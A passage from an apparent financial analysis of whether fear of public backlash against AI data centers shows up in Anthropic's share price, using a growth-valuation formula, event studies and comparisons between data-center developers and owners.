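The required return is what investors demand for holding a risky share. Suppose it is 10% and they expect growth of 8%. The company is then worth 50 times next year's payments. If blocked data centers reduce expected growth to about 7.3%, the value falls by a quarter, to 37.5 times those payments. It falls by the same amount if expected growth stays at 8% but fear of a bubble raises the required return to about 10.7%. A drop from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion is also a quarter, and the price alone would not show which change caused it. This formula assumes steady growth forever, which no young company achieves, but a more realistic one would have more unknowns and the same problem.

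A discount could also be real but too small to notice. If investors saw a 10% chance that public opposition would cut the company's value by 30%, they would take about 3% off the price, or roughly $2.50 a share. Anthropic's shares moved by almost six times that amount within half an hour of opening.

The price also reflects the views of relatively few owners. Bhuiyan's valuation implies that Anthropic has about 13.4 billion shares, and the offering put 1.127 billion of them, or 8%, on the market. Enthusiasts could still set the price if the investors who most feared the backlash declined to buy.

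### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Economists usually deal with this problem through an event study, which measures how a share reacts to a single piece of unexpected news. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, then subtract that movement from the share's actual move on the day of the news. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, it should fall 3% on a day when the market falls 2%. If it falls 5% that day, and a large state has just banned new data centers, the other 2 percentage points are a rough estimate of the ban's effect on the price.

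Anthropic's shares can't be used in this way for the midterms because they were not yet trading. Queensland's delay of Anthropic's planned data center is also a poor test, because it came within days of the listing and estimating how the shares normally move with the market would take months of prices. The delay also concerned only one unbuilt site. A moratorium in 2027 in a state as important as Georgia would be a much better test, provided that it surprised investors and that Anthropic released no results or new model the same day.

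For the midterms, comparing companies that were already listed would be more informative. If investors feared that opponents would block construction, shares in developers still waiting for permits should have fallen after the vote. Shares in owners of finished data centers should have done better, because scarcity would let those owners raise rents. If investors doubted the demand for AI, shares in both groups should have fallen. Comparing developers with many planned projects in Georgia or Ohio with those building mainly elsewhere would help remove the effect of national news.

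The comparison would still be imperfect because many companies belong to both groups. Digital Realty, for example, owns finished data centers and is building more. Investors had also seen the polls before 3 November, so share prices would already have reflected part of any loss.
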